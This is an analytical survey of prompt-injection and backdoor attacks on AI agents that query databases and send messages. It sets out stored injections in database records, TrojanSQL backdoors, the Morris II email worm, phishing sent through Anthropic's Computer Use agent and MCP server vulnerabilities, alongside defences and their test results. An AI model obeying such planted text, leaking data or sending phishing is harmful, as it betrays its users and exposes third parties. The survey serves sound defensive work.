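Models may have become much safer since GPT-3.5, but comparing these figures with its 100% rates can't show this, because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues fixed all their attacks in advance and did not adjust those that failed, whereas the earlier researchers kept improving theirs, as a persistent attacker would. For the first four techniques, Wang and colleagues also counted any unauthorised effect as a success, even one confined to a single reply, which is a much easier standard to meet than changing an email address. A planted false fact counted if the agent's figure came within 10% of the attacker's target.

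The comparison between models is also rough, because with 25 attacks per technique, the difference between 24% and 48% is six successes and could be chance. Newer versions of all four models have since come out.

The low rates for false claims of identity are encouraging, because the claim "I am user 2" had worked every time on GPT-3.5. But here the claim was in the data rather than in the user's own message, so a model may have had more reason to doubt it.

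Wang and colleagues tested two commercial services in May 2026 under their default access settings. Planted SQL failed in all 25 attempts on Databricks Genie Code and succeeded in 24% of attempts on Google's BigQuery agent. Genie Code often cited a policy when it refused. However, planted SQL also never succeeded against DeepAnalyze, an open-source agent built on a small model with weaker safety training, even though DeepAnalyze was very vulnerable to several other techniques. A 0% success rate for one technique is therefore weak evidence that a system is secure.

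The open-source agents ran on SQLite, a database without user accounts or permissions, so these tests provide little evidence about a newer model that accesses its database through a well-restricted account.

### Backdoored models

All the attacks so far use a model that nobody has tampered with. An attacker who can influence the model's training may not need to inject anything into the database. *On the Security Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (2022) describes how an insider at a model's supplier could plant a backdoor in a text-to-SQL model, which turns questions into database queries. The insider adds a few training examples that pair a trigger sentence with a malicious command. The trained model writes that command when it receives the trigger, but it can still answer ordinary test questions well, so normal testing may not reveal the backdoor. The triggers in these experiments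 were complete sentences chosen in advance, which is the simplest version of the attack.

*Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a literature review, describes a more targeted backdoor called TrojanSQL. One variant adds an always-true alternative to the query's condition, so that a query for one customer's order returns everyone's. The other attaches a second query that fetches private information. According to the review, a few poisoned examples were enough for high success rates.

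The limits have to apply to the rows that the finished query can reach. A filter on incoming tickets would do little, because the trigger may be an innocent sentence. Read-only access would not help, because both variants only read data.

### Four defences and what each stopped

The 2023 preprint proposed four defences and tested them on an open-source bookshop to which the researchers had added a chatbot. Without defences, all seven attacks worked there too; the stored ones arrived in product reviews. With the defences switched on, the results were:

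| Defence | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|
| Read-only database role | Both table deletions, the phone number change and the email change |
| Query rewriting | Both attacks that read other users' data |
| Preloaded user data | Both attacks that read other users' data |
| Second model as a guard | The false answer and the email change |

No defence stopped all seven attacks, and only the guard stopped the false-answer attack. In that attack, the database runs a legitimate query and returns a job description that everyone may read, so database controls have nothing to block.

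#### A read-only role

A database role is a named set of permissions. The developer creates a read-only role for the chatbot and another role for the rest of the site. If the model writes a command to delete a table, the database rejects it, regardless of the prompt. This adds almost no delay because databases check permissions anyway.

Such a role can still read everything in the tables open to it, but the developer can also deny it access to whole tables. A chatbot that only answers questions about jobs doesn't need access to `users`, and blocking that table would stop the two reading attacks as well.

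The conference paper replaces the role with a program that checks each query and allows only `SELECT` statements, which read data. Pedro and colleagues did this because they were building an add-on for LangChain, and roles have to be set up in the database. The check stopped the same attacks and took 0.7 milliseconds. It's more fragile than a role, though, because a coding flaw in the checker may let a write through. *Words Become SQL* mentions published vulnerabilities in which attackers got past supposedly read-only tools. A developer can easily use both the check and a role.

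#### Rewriting the query

Query rewriting limits which rows a query can read. Suppose user 5 persuades the model to ask for every email address:

```sql
SELECT email FROM users
```

Before this reaches the database, a program replaces the table's name with a smaller query that selects only the rows user 5 may see:

```sql
SELECT email FROM (
  SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5
) AS users_alias
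```

The inner query produces a temporary table with one row. The model's query then runs on that table and returns only user 5's address. The number 5 has to come from the site's login, because if it came from the conversation, the user could again falsely claim to be user 2.

Nesting the restriction inside the query also stops an `OR` in the model's own condition from bypassing it, which could happen if the program just added `AND user_id = 5` at the end. Even TrojanSQL's always-true condition can then return only rows that user 5 is already allowed to see.

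In the preprint's tests, rewriting took 1.87 milliseconds on average. The developer has to list every sensitive table and the condition for each. Data is left exposed if the list is incomplete or if the program misses a place where a query uses one of those tables.

#### Preloading the user's data

The site can also fetch the user's own details before the conversation and put them in the prompt. The agent can then answer a question about the user's email address without querying the database. This suits small amounts of data, since long prompts are slower and cost more.

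Preloading stopped both reading attacks in the tests, but it doesn't remove any access. If the connection can still read `users`, a cleverer prompt might get the model to query the table. The chatbot no longer needs the table, so the developer can also block the chatbot's access to it, which makes preloading much safer.

#### A second model as a guard

The guard is a separate model that examines query results for injected instructions before the main model receives them. It has no access to the database. In the preprint, each check added about 0.4 seconds, or 8% to 20% of the chatbot's response time.

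The conference paper compares three versions of the guard on 60 malicious texts from the two security analysts. When GPT-3.5 received only the query results, it caught 55% of the texts. Adding the user's question raised this to 88%, and asking the model to write a sentence of reasoning first raised it to 100%. The question probably helps because an instruction to change an email address is out of place in an answer about jobs. These additions did not help when GPT-4 was the guard, where the same three versions caught 98%, 95% and 93%.

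The final version first runs a small, fast detector and calls the larger model only if the detector finds nothing. It caught 99.55% of 1,120 malicious texts, missing five, and took about 0.43 seconds per text. It raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%.

These are good results, but the researchers produced many of the 1,120 texts by having a model reword the analysts' attacks, and nobody designed them to deceive this guard. Pedro and colleagues call the guard a partial mitigation because an attacker can also inject instructions into a second model. An attacker who can post as many job descriptions as they like needs only one to get through. The guard is useful against false answers, where few other controls apply, but a read-only role protects better against the email change.

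### Who may see which row

Developers might be able to train the model itself to respect permissions. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) notes that text-to-SQL models have mostly aimed at correct queries, on the assumption that the database will enforce permissions afterwards. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) tests whether models can follow permissions themselves. The model receives a question and a role with certain permissions. It must decide whether the role may have the answer and, if so, write a correct query that stays within those permissions. The benchmark bases the correct decision on an expert's query, which it treats as using exactly the data needed to answer the question.

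A model that understands permissions could save users from confusing errors by explaining a refusal or suggesting a permitted question. It can't replace enforcement, because even a high-scoring model makes some wrong decisions.

The preprint describes database permissions as applying only to whole tables. But PostgreSQL, the database behind the job site, also supports row-level security, in which the database itself adds a condition to every query on a table. For the shop, a developer could write:

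```sql
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders FOR SELECT
USING (customer_id = current_setting('shop.customer_id')::int);
```

The program sets `shop.customer_id` from the customer's login before it runs the model's query. Once the developer has switched on row-level security for `orders`, the query can find only that customer's orders. The effect resembles query rewriting, but the database applies the rule wherever a query uses the table, so no separate program has to find every mention of it. Row-level security also stops an agent working on customer 77's ticket from fetching customer 78's order, which a read-only account would allow.

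By default, PostgreSQL exempts a table's owner and the database's administrators from row-level rules, so the agent needs a less powerful account. A query can also change a setting such as `shop.customer_id`, even from inside a `SELECT`, so a model under prompt injection could write SQL that changes the customer number and then reads the orders. The program has to refuse such queries or connect through an account tied to one customer whose identity the SQL can't alter.

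Wang and colleagues point to a more common mistake, in which an agent connects through one shared account with broad access, as the shop's agent does. In their example, a user asks for a guide to every tax table, with sample rows, and receives personal records that the user's own account could not open.

Rules about rows also don't determine what a user may learn from totals. In another of their examples, an analyst may see total tax by region but not any one person's tax. The analyst asks for the total over all regions and then for the total without the North, where only one taxpayer lives. Subtracting the second total from the first gives that person's tax, although each query was permitted. A system can reduce this risk by refusing totals over very small groups, adding a little random noise or limiting the number of queries. It has to apply these limits across the whole session. Refusing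 totals over small groups would not be enough on its own here, because neither total covers a small group.

### A menu of prepared queries

The defences above try to contain a query that the model has written. Alternatively, a developer can write the query and let the model supply only the values, as in the shop's `order_status` tool. Pedro and colleagues make this their first recommendation to developers. They rejected ordinary tools for cleaning SQL inputs because, when the model writes the whole query, there is no separate input to inspect.

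Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe a general version, the action-selector pattern. The developer writes a list of permitted actions, which may include SQL queries with placeholders. The model only translates the user's request into one of these actions and its values. For the job site, an entry could be:

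```sql
SELECT title, salary FROM job_postings
WHERE location = ?
ORDER BY salary DESC LIMIT ?
```

For the question about London, the model chooses this entry and supplies "London" and 5. The two table deletions and the changes to users' details become impossible because no menu entry performs them. An entry for looking up one's own email address would take the user number from the login, so claiming to be user 2 would have no effect. A backdoored model could choose the wrong entry or the wrong city, but it couldn't add a condition or a second query.

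Prepared queries alone don't stop the false answer, because the model may still report that there are no jobs after reading a malicious job description from the database. In the full action-selector pattern, the program shows the results directly to the user and never returns them to the model. This stops the stored attack, but the user gets a plain list of jobs instead of an answer in natural language.

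The larger drawback, as with any narrow tool, is inflexibility. The entry above can't find jobs by employer or compare London salaries with those in Leeds. Placeholders also hold only values, not the names of tables or columns, so a visitor who wants to sort by date instead of salary needs a second query or a short list of permitted columns. A dozen entries may cover nearly every ticket for a support agent that mostly looks up orders, but an analyst exploring sales figures would soon need queries that the menu doesn't include.

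For an SQL agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues turn to a looser design, plan-then-execute, in which the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. This can stop text in a job description from making the agent add an `UPDATE`, provided the plan fixes the text of each query. If the plan specifies only two calls to `run_query`, the model might write the second query after reading the attacker's text. But fixing the queries in advance removes the SQL agent's main advantage over the SQL chain, the ability to use what it learns from one query to write the next.

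## Experiments on agents that send messages

The stored attacks on SQL agents changed records or falsified answers. If an agent also has a messaging tool, text a stranger left in a database, an email or a web page can make the agent leak private data or send phishing messages from a real account.

### Two harms from one tool

Suppose that Nina works in the shop's accounts department, and that injected text leads the agent to make one of these calls to `send_message`:

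```
                    Leak                      Phishing
Sender:             support@shop.example      support@shop.example
Recipient:          drop@outsider.example     nina@shop.example
Body:               customer records          false IT notice with a link
Type check:         passed                    passed
SPF, DKIM, DMARC:   passed                    passed
```

Both calls pass a type check because each recipient is a well-formed address and each body is text. Both emails pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC because they come from the shop's mail server. In the leak, the recipient is the attacker, who has no reason to reject the message. In the phishing case, the checks may even help the attacker, because Nina may have learned to look for misspelt domains and the shop's domain is spelt correctly.

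A leak requires an agent that can read something private, and usually a recipient who shouldn't have it. Phishing requires neither, and the agent may send the message to someone it writes to every day, so the message's false content may be the only thing wrong with the tool call.

### A phishing email from a database record

Park, in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, describes how a database record can lead to phishing. He built a test agent called Pandora, which answers questions from a sample database. The attack works like this:

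1. The attacker writes an instruction in a field that customers can fill in, such as feedback or delivery notes.
2. A customer service representative asks the agent for that customer's purchases.
3. The model writes a harmless query, and the database returns the record with the attacker's text in it.
4. The program passes the result to the model for a summary. The attacker's text tells the model to drop the summary and write an email that imitates a security notice from the company's IT department.
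5. The agent sends the email to staff. It contains a link that displays a genuine-looking address but leads to a malicious site.

Database controls don't block the query because it is legitimate, as with the false answer on the job site. The damage comes from letting the model send email when it only needs to write a summary. Park says the attack depends on the service allowing further actions after it retrieves the data, so a developer could stop this version by removing the mail tool from the summarising step.

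Park also describes a variant that uses a vector store, which finds entries by similarity of meaning. The attacker adds an entry with a plausible title, and anyone who later searches for a similar title may retrieve it, so one planted entry can affect many users. Park explains how both versions work but gives no figures for how often a model would obey the planted text.

### Phishing from a user's own account

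Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, attacked agents that operate a web browser for an individual. They wrote a Reddit post with text saying that the agent was an email-writing assistant and directing it to a website they controlled. The website contained a finished email asking a parent for money, with instructions to choose the contact named "Mom" in the user's Gmail account. The attacker therefore didn't need to know the mother's address, or even who the user was.

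The researchers tested this on Computer Use, an Anthropic agent from late 2024 that controls a computer through its screen. They tried two emails five times each, one asking for a payment and the other for credit card details. The agent sent the email in all ten trials.

Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 75%, and the set-up favoured the attacker. Each trial began with the agent at the malicious post, so the result doesn't account for agents that never find it. The agent also couldn't start with Gmail open, so the researchers assumed that the user had put the login details in the agent's standing instructions. They had intended to use MultiOn, an agent with direct access to the user's logged-in browser, but its service had closed.

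In a related test, the same agent gave a stored credit card number to a fake shop in all ten trials when it reached the shop through the Reddit post, but in none of ten when the researchers gave it the shop's address directly. The agent seems to have trusted the site because a familiar platform linked to it. Li and colleagues recommend an allowlist of websites, which would have blocked the fake shop even if Reddit had been on the list.

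### Worms that spread through email assistants

A phishing email can also carry the injection that produced it, as in the email worm that Greshake and colleagues described in 2023. In their simulation, the user asked the assistant to check for new mail, and an injected email made the model request the contact list and write a copy of the email to every contact.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, studied a less obvious way to spread. They named their worm Morris II, after the Morris worm that spread across the internet in 1988. It targets assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means that the program searches stored documents for material related to the task and adds it to the model's prompt. An infection proceeds as follows:

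1. The attacker emails a user, and the user's assistant stores the email with the rest of the mailbox.
2. The user later asks the assistant to write to somebody else. It retrieves several old emails as background, including the attacker's.
3. The attacker's text tells the model to write a normal email, then copy the attacker's instructions into it and add private information from the other retrieved emails.
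4. The new recipient's assistant stores this email and can pass it on in the same way.

The user or the mail program chooses who receives each email, and the Morris II worm changes only what the email contains, so stolen data reaches the attacker only if the user happens to write to them. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the attacker's aim as embarrassing users or spreading spam and propaganda.

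The main experiment used 100 emails from each of 20 employees in the Enron dataset, a public collection of emails from the failed energy company. Each mailbox also contained the worm, and an assistant using Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote 3,000 emails. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails as background, the worm copied itself and leaked data in about 20% of replies and expanded drafts. It succeeded less often when the assistant wrote a new email from only a subject line. The worm began with a paragraph about Enron to make it resemble the other emails, but few subject lines mentioned the company.

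The worm rarely failed once the assistant had retrieved it. In a simulated chain of 20 employees, it copied itself and leaked data more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh employee, but its success rate fell to between 40% and 80% by the last. Retrieval was probably the main obstacle, and the small mailboxes made retrieval easier. Twenty emails were 20% of each mailbox, but would be only 0.2% of a mailbox of 10,000. An attacker could compensate for a larger mailbox by sending several emails on different subjects.

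The researchers also built a guard that compares the model's input with its output, because a worm has to copy its own text. It detected every worm in their tests and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of harmless cases. Such a guard would not detect a leak that doesn't repeat the attacker's instructions.

*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated the attack on Falcon3, an open model from December 2024, and found that it still worked. *AgentWorm* (2026) claims the first demonstration of a complete self-spreading attack in a production-scale system of agents. These are all experiments by researchers. Cohen and colleagues avoided existing mail services so as not to release a real worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Morris II shows such a worm is feasible but doesn't show that anyone has observed one on public email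 systems.

### AgentDojo's messaging tasks

Single demonstrations don't allow much comparison between models, so *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a standard test. It has four simulated environments, two of which centre on messages. Workspace contains email, a calendar and a cloud drive. Slack imitates the workplace chat service and also lets the agent read web pages.

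Each AgentDojo test case combines an ordinary request with an attacker's goal. In Slack, the user might ask the agent to invite Dora, whose email address is on her website, while the attacker wants it to send Alice a phishing link. In Workspace, the user might ask how many appointments they have today, while the attacker wants a security code sent to an outside address. AgentDojo places the attacker's text somewhere the agent is likely to read while carrying out the request, such as a web page or an email.

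After the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the environment, for example to see whether Alice has received the link. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a model as the judge because the injected text might deceive it too. The test originally had 629 cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it now has over 900.

In 2024, the attacks on GPT-4o in Slack succeeded in 92% of cases. The researchers suggest this was because the attacker controlled much of the text that the tools returned. Attacks with conspicuously sensitive goals, such as emailing a security code, rarely succeeded. The standard attack posed as an important message from the user. Across all four environments, it worked about half as often when it got the user's name wrong, but an attacker who emails someone usually knows their name.

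Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, ran AgentDojo on 13 models. They gave the agent an extra tool controlled by the attacker, and placed the same malicious text either in the tool's output or in its description, which the model reads before choosing a tool. For four of the models, the success rates in the messaging environments were:

| Model | Slack, tool output | Slack, tool description | Workspace, tool output | Workspace, tool description |
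|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 12.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.0% | 4.0% | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.0% | 98.1% | 2.7% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 28.6% | 0.0% | 30.4% |

The two newer models were much better than the older models at ignoring instructions in a tool's output, which is where a malicious email or chat message would appear. But they were worse at ignoring a malicious tool description. The supplier of a malicious MCP server can write such a description, but an outsider who can only send messages can't.

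GPT-5.4's 0% covers more than 200 cases in the two environments, so it is good evidence that the model resists this particular attack. But Sakib and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues in their tests of data agents, did not revise attacks that failed. *AgentPhishing* (2026) notes that anyone with access to a commercial model can write a program that scores how well phishing emails work against that model and improves them.

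Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tested agents in over 50 simulated services, using attacks that a program had first refined in this way against a substitute agent. Services built around communication, such as Gmail and WhatsApp, were much easier to attack than PayPal or online shops. Agents seemed more cautious when money was plainly involved. Across all services, about a quarter of the attacks succeeded against even the most resistant agent, Claude Code.

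*Multimodal-SEA* (2026) tests personal agents built on more recent models against social engineering, which is deception of the kind used in phishing. With GPT-5.4 as the attacker, attacks succeeded in 11.7% of cases against Claude Opus 5, 14.3% against Kimi K3 and 34.8% against GLM 5.3 Flash. The test differs too much from AgentDojo to show a trend, but 11.7% is still a high rate if an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, at least one in ten would succeed about 71% of the time. The true figure may be lower, because a model that detects a trick once will probably detect it again.

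### Flaws in deployed assistants

Products may behave differently from simulations because they have their own prompts, filters and permissions. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) tests 63 real email applications against an attacker who knows only the victim's address and can only send an email.

A plain instruction to forward private mail conflicts with the user's request, and models often ignore it. Wu and colleagues instead made the attacker's email look like a technical notice, such as a storage or delivery error, and presented the harmful action as the repair. Searching, sending or deleting mail then appears to be part of the model's job. In 480 controlled trials, this approach succeeded 73.54% of the time, while ready-made injections, including one from AgentDojo, succeeded only 4.58% to 8.13% of the time, so testing only with standard wording can miss a serious weakness.

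The attack took control of all 63 applications at least once, and needed fewer than two attempts on average. Depending on an application's permissions, the attacker could collect private data, send phishing emails, mislead the user or disrupt the mailbox. The researchers notified 67 vendors, of which 22 formally acknowledged the risk. The findings led to 16 CVE identifiers, the reference numbers for publicly recorded software vulnerabilities. These results are much stronger evidence about products than tests on a simulated mailbox, but they don't establish that criminals have used the flaws.

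Wu and colleagues found that a program could block their attack by checking an email's claim about the mailbox before acting on it. If an email says the mailbox is full, the program can ask the mail server whether it is. None of the applications did this. The check works against false technical notices, but an attacker could invent a story that no mail server can verify, such as an urgent request from a manager.

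*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports a flaw in how assistants recognise senders. A mail tool usually gives the model several emails as one piece of text, separated by formatting. By imitating that formatting inside an email, an attacker can make part of it look like a separate message from someone else. The researchers confirmed that this works on ChatGPT and Claude when they are connected to email. They also made Claude Code attribute text in Slack to the wrong origin. The Slack MCP server marked each message with a line naming its author, and an attacker could type a similar line.

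SPF, DKIM and DMARC can't detect this forgery, because the email may come from the address in its header. The false sender appears only in the text the model reads. A program that needs to know who wrote a message should therefore take the sender from the mail system's record, not from the model's answer.

### Limiting who can receive a message

A recipient allowlist is a list of permitted addresses, which the program checks before it sends anything. Suppose the shop gives its staff a second agent, which reads tickets and emails summaries to colleagues. Its mail tool accepts only addresses in the staff directory. Text injected into a ticket then leads the agent to attempt two messages:

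```
Recipient               Body                          Decision
drop@outsider.example   customer records              refused
nina@shop.example       false IT notice with a link   sent
```

The allowlist stops the leak without examining the body, so the wording of the attacker's ticket doesn't matter. But it permits the phishing email because Nina is a colleague. She may follow the link and enter her password on the attacker's page. The attacker can then log in as Nina and download the customer records that the allowlist kept from leaking.

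The program has to check every way a message can reach someone, including the copy fields, calendar invitations and the members of mailing lists. It should also compare complete addresses, because a program that accepts any address ending in `shop.example` would accept one at `myshop.example`, which could belong to anyone.

A stricter rule allows only recipients whom the user named in the current request. If a staff member asks the agent to summarise a ticket for Omar, the program can look up Omar in the directory and block any message to Nina. This would stop the phishing email in the example. It would also have stopped the email to "Mom", whom only the attacker's website had mentioned, and the worm that wrote to every contact.

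The program has to take the recipient's name from what the user typed. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the attacker planted a fake email thread in which the user seemed to have approved a request for data. The agent accepted this as consent and sent the data. A program that checked only the user's own request would not have found the recipient there. PACT, a system that tracks where each argument came from, can enforce this kind of rule.

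But some legitimate requests don't contain the address. In AgentDojo, the user asks the agent to invite Dora without giving her address, so the agent has to find it on her website. An attacker who controls that page can supply their own address. The program could ask the user to confirm any address that comes from outside the directory, though this adds a step.

Rules about recipients don't help when the correct recipient is the attacker. If an attacker emails the user and the user asks the assistant to reply, the reply correctly goes to the attacker, and the injected text only has to make the model include something private. The shop's support agent has the same problem when it answers a malicious ticket.

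*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) addresses this by proposing that the assistant should use only documents that everyone in an exchange may see. The model can't leak other documents because it never receives them. This would also limit what Morris II could reveal, although the worm could still copy itself. However, somebody has to record who may see each document, which is easier for a company's shared files than for a personal mailbox.

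### Drafts, links and sending limits

Having the assistant draft messages for a person to send should stop many of the attacks above. A user who had asked for help with shopping would notice a draft asking their mother for rent money, and the version of Morris II that Cohen and colleagues tested put the stolen data under a conspicuous heading. This protection fails if the person sends drafts without reading them or if the harmful part looks normal. According to *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, an attacker can extract private information even when the user makes the final decision on each draft.

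*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) includes an attack in which injected text makes the assistant end each email with an invitation to arrange a meeting through a web address chosen by the attacker. This would be hard to notice because many people have such a line in their signature. To help the user notice attacks, the program should show the full address of every recipient and the real destination of every link.

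The program can also remove links from anything the agent writes, or permit only links to the company's own sites. This would make Park's false IT notice much less useful, because it was meant to send staff to a malicious page. The program has to remove plain web addresses too, since many mail programs turn them into links automatically. Filtering links doesn't stop phishing that asks for a reply or a bank transfer, and the email to "Mom" asked for money through a payment account without a link.

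Removing links also blocks one way to bypass a recipient allowlist. A link to an attacker's server can contain private data in its address. If the agent posts such a link in a permitted Slack channel and Slack fetches a preview of the page, the server receives the data even though no outsider was a recipient. Images that load from the web can leak data the same way in email.

A sending limit caps how many messages an agent can send in a given time, or how many people it can address at once. The shop could allow its staff agent ten emails an hour and require approval for any message to more than three people. That would slow a phishing campaign and give someone time to notice it. The limit has to be in the mail tool or mail server, where injected text can't change it.

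A limit on the number of emails an agent can send does little against a leak, because one email can contain the whole customer table. Such a limit would have interrupted the 2023 worm, which wrote to every contact at once. Morris II would have stayed under any limit that allowed the user's normal mail, because it added its text only to emails that the user was already sending.

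## Vulnerability reports on database servers

Vulnerability reports concern the code that handles a tool call after the model has made it, whereas the experiments on SQL and messaging agents mostly tested whether a model would follow an attacker's text. In each report, a researcher or vendor names a program and its affected versions, explains a flaw, and often supplies a working attack that others can repeat.

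One working attack proves that a version is exploitable, but it doesn't show how many people run that version, how many of their servers an attacker could reach, or whether anyone has tried. The usual severity score, CVSS, rates how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do on a scale up to 10, not how often attacks happen. Another score, EPSS, estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The two scores can differ widely. Snyk's *SQL Injection Affecting sqlite-mcp package* (2026) describes a flaw in a small MCP server unaffiliated with Anthropic. A working attack exists, but the EPSS score is 0.04%.

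### Stored instructions in the SQLite server

Anthropic published a set of reference servers to show developers how to build their own. One of them connected agents to SQLite, a small database that keeps its data in a single file. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* reports that this server inserted its arguments directly into the text of an SQL statement, so the database could interpret part of a value, such as the apostrophe in O'Brien, as SQL.

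Trend Micro's example is a support system much like the imaginary shop's. Customers submit tickets through a web form, and an agent later works through the tickets marked "open". A filter may check tickets for prompt injection while they are still marked "pending". The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker submits a ticket whose text closes the quotation early. The rest of the text completes a made-up ticket and adds a second one.
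2. The server stores both tickets. The attacker has marked the second one "open", so it skips the filter.
3. A support engineer or an automated process asks the agent to deal with the open tickets.
4. The model reads the instructions in the second ticket and emails a file of customer data to the attacker.

The attacker could have typed the same instructions into an ordinary ticket. SQL injection also let them set a column that isn't on the web form, which in this case determined whether the filter would examine the ticket. The last two steps need no flaw in the code, because the mail tool executes whatever call the model makes. Repairing the server would therefore limit the attacker to ordinary tickets, which go through the filter, but it wouldn't make the model better at ignoring such instructions. Trend Micro doesn't measure how often a model would follow the stored instructions.

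Trend Micro mainly recommends parameterised queries as the fix. Its sample patch accepts a query and a separate list of values, and rejects any query that contains a semicolon. Banning semicolons would not be enough by itself, because a single `INSERT` statement can add several rows. The model still writes the query, so the patch protects the database only if the model puts the customer's text in the list rather than in the query itself. A narrower tool for adding tickets, with an `INSERT` statement written by a developer, would not rely on the model to do this.

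### The dispute over copies

Anthropic archived the SQLite server on 29 May 2025, leaving the code public but no longer maintaining it. Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June. Anthropic replied that the flaw was "out of scope" because the code was an archived demonstration, and it planned no patch. Trend Micro accepts that Anthropic had clearly labelled the code as a reference implementation not meant for production, but it worries that developers had copied the code over 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it, and that each copy keeps the flaw until its owner fixes it.

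The figure of 5,000 is a poor guide to how many agents are vulnerable. It counts forks, which are copies of a whole repository made on the code-sharing site GitHub. The SQLite server shared its repository with Anthropic's other reference servers, so many people may have forked it for a different server or never run their copy. Trend Micro suggests that many copies are probably in production, but this is a guess. Developers can also copy code without forking the repository, and the count leaves out those copies.

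Some owners have repaired their code. In *SQLite MCP Server (Upgraded)*, a forum post from September 2025, the developer of a successor to Anthropic's server reports adding parameter binding and tests for SQL injection. These changes protect the successor's users. Anthropic's reply reasonably addresses who should repair the old code, but anyone still running an unrepaired copy remains exposed.

### Leaving the read-only transaction

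Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL was supposed to let agents read a database without changing it. The server started a read-only transaction, ran the model's query and then undid the transaction. A transaction is a group of statements that the database either completes or undoes together, and PostgreSQL refuses to change ordinary tables during a read-only one.

Datadog's *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains how a query could escape. The server's database library accepted several statements in one piece of text, separated by semicolons. An attacker could therefore supply a query that ended the transaction first:

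```
Server:  start a read-only transaction
Query:   end the transaction; delete the tables
Server:  undo the transaction
```

By the third line, there is no transaction left to undo, and the tables are gone. In Datadog's example, someone tells a chatbot that they are preparing a database for migration and asks it to run the query exactly as written. A cautious model might refuse. Datadog's demonstration shows what the server does once it receives the query, and the server does the same thing whether the query comes from a model that complied or a person with direct access.

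Datadog recommends connecting through a database account with few permissions, which would stop the deletion. But it found another attack that needs no permission to change any table. The server kept its database connections open and reused them for later calls. A query could end the transaction and then set a time limit of one millisecond for every later query on that connection. It had to end the transaction first because undoing the transaction would also undo the new time limit. Other users' queries would then fail if they took longer than a millisecond, until the connection had been idle for ten seconds.

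Datadog's patch blocks both routes. It sends the query as a prepared statement, which in PostgreSQL can contain only one statement, and closes the connection after each call.

The patch reached few users. Another researcher had reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the package first came out. Datadog reported it independently in April 2025 and supplied the patch. Zed Industries, which maintained its own version of the server, released a fixed package eight days later. Anthropic fixed its source code and archived the server on 29 May, but did not publish a fixed package. According to Socket's page for the rival package *postgres-mcp-hardened*, the last release of Anthropic's package dates from December 2024.

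In August 2025, a month after Anthropic had marked the Postgres server package as deprecated, Datadog still counted 21,000 downloads a week, plus 1,000 of a ready-made Docker image. Socket's *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres*, an undated page about the package, lists 63,270 weekly downloads, and another copy of the page lists 61,057, both about three times Datadog's figure. Automated builds inflate such figures, and some users will have connected the server through an account that can't write. Even so, these download counts are better evidence for the researchers' concern than the count of SQLite copies, because everyone who downloads this package gets this particular server.

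The code also spread by copying. Node.js Security found nearly the same code in a repository owned by the database company Xata, whose developers responded by removing the server.

### Flaws in other vendors' servers

Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, used an automated tool, partly based on AI, to review about 300 official MCP servers. Unlike Anthropic's servers, these can't be described as only examples. In research presented in 2026, Akamai describes flaws in three of them that connect to databases.

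The first vulnerability was in the MCP server for Apache Doris, a database for analysing large amounts of data. The server had more protection than most: it verified each user's login, assigned the user a clearance level and checked every query before running it. But the function that ran queries took the database name as a separate argument, which the server did not check. The server put this name in front of the query, so an attacker could supply SQL instead of a name. The query checker might miss the added SQL because it examined only the first part of the combined text. Apache issued a patch on 30 December 2025, about a month after Akamai's report.

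Apache's *CVE-2025-58337* covers a different flaw in Doris, which allowed someone with a read-only account to make changes. Apache advised operators to upgrade to version 0.6.0, but Akamai lists version 0.6 among those that still don't check the database name.

The second server, made by StarTree, connects agents to Apache Pinot, a database for fast-changing data. When a developer ran it as a web service, it accepted connections on every network interface and required no login. It checked only that a query began with `SELECT`, so anyone who could reach the server could read any table. Akamai says this could lead to a full takeover of the database, and the flaw received the maximum CVSS score of 10. StarTree added an optional login two weeks after Akamai contacted the company. The login keeps strangers out, but Akamai says the query check is still weak.

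One tool in Alibaba's server for its RDS database service searches descriptions of the tables in a database, and anyone who could reach the tool could use it without logging in. The descriptions may reveal table names and other details that would help an attacker plan further steps. Parameterised queries would not help because the problem does not involve SQL injection. Alibaba declined to make a change, and Akamai took the matter to the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and vendors handle disclosures.

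Three vulnerable servers out of 300 doesn't mean that 1% are vulnerable, because an automated review can miss flaws and Akamai presents the three as samples of a wider problem. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, a study of how common exploitable flaws of all kinds are, estimates that between 3.1% and 8.6% of repositories are affected.

### Four ways to enforce "read-only"

Servers advertised as read-only seem to be especially prone to flaws. In a September 2026 talk, *How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)*, Hildebrand (2026) reported finding weaknesses in 18 of the 19 he examined, each within 30 minutes. The sample is small and may not be typical, but the result would be unlikely if the usual methods of enforcing read-only access worked well.

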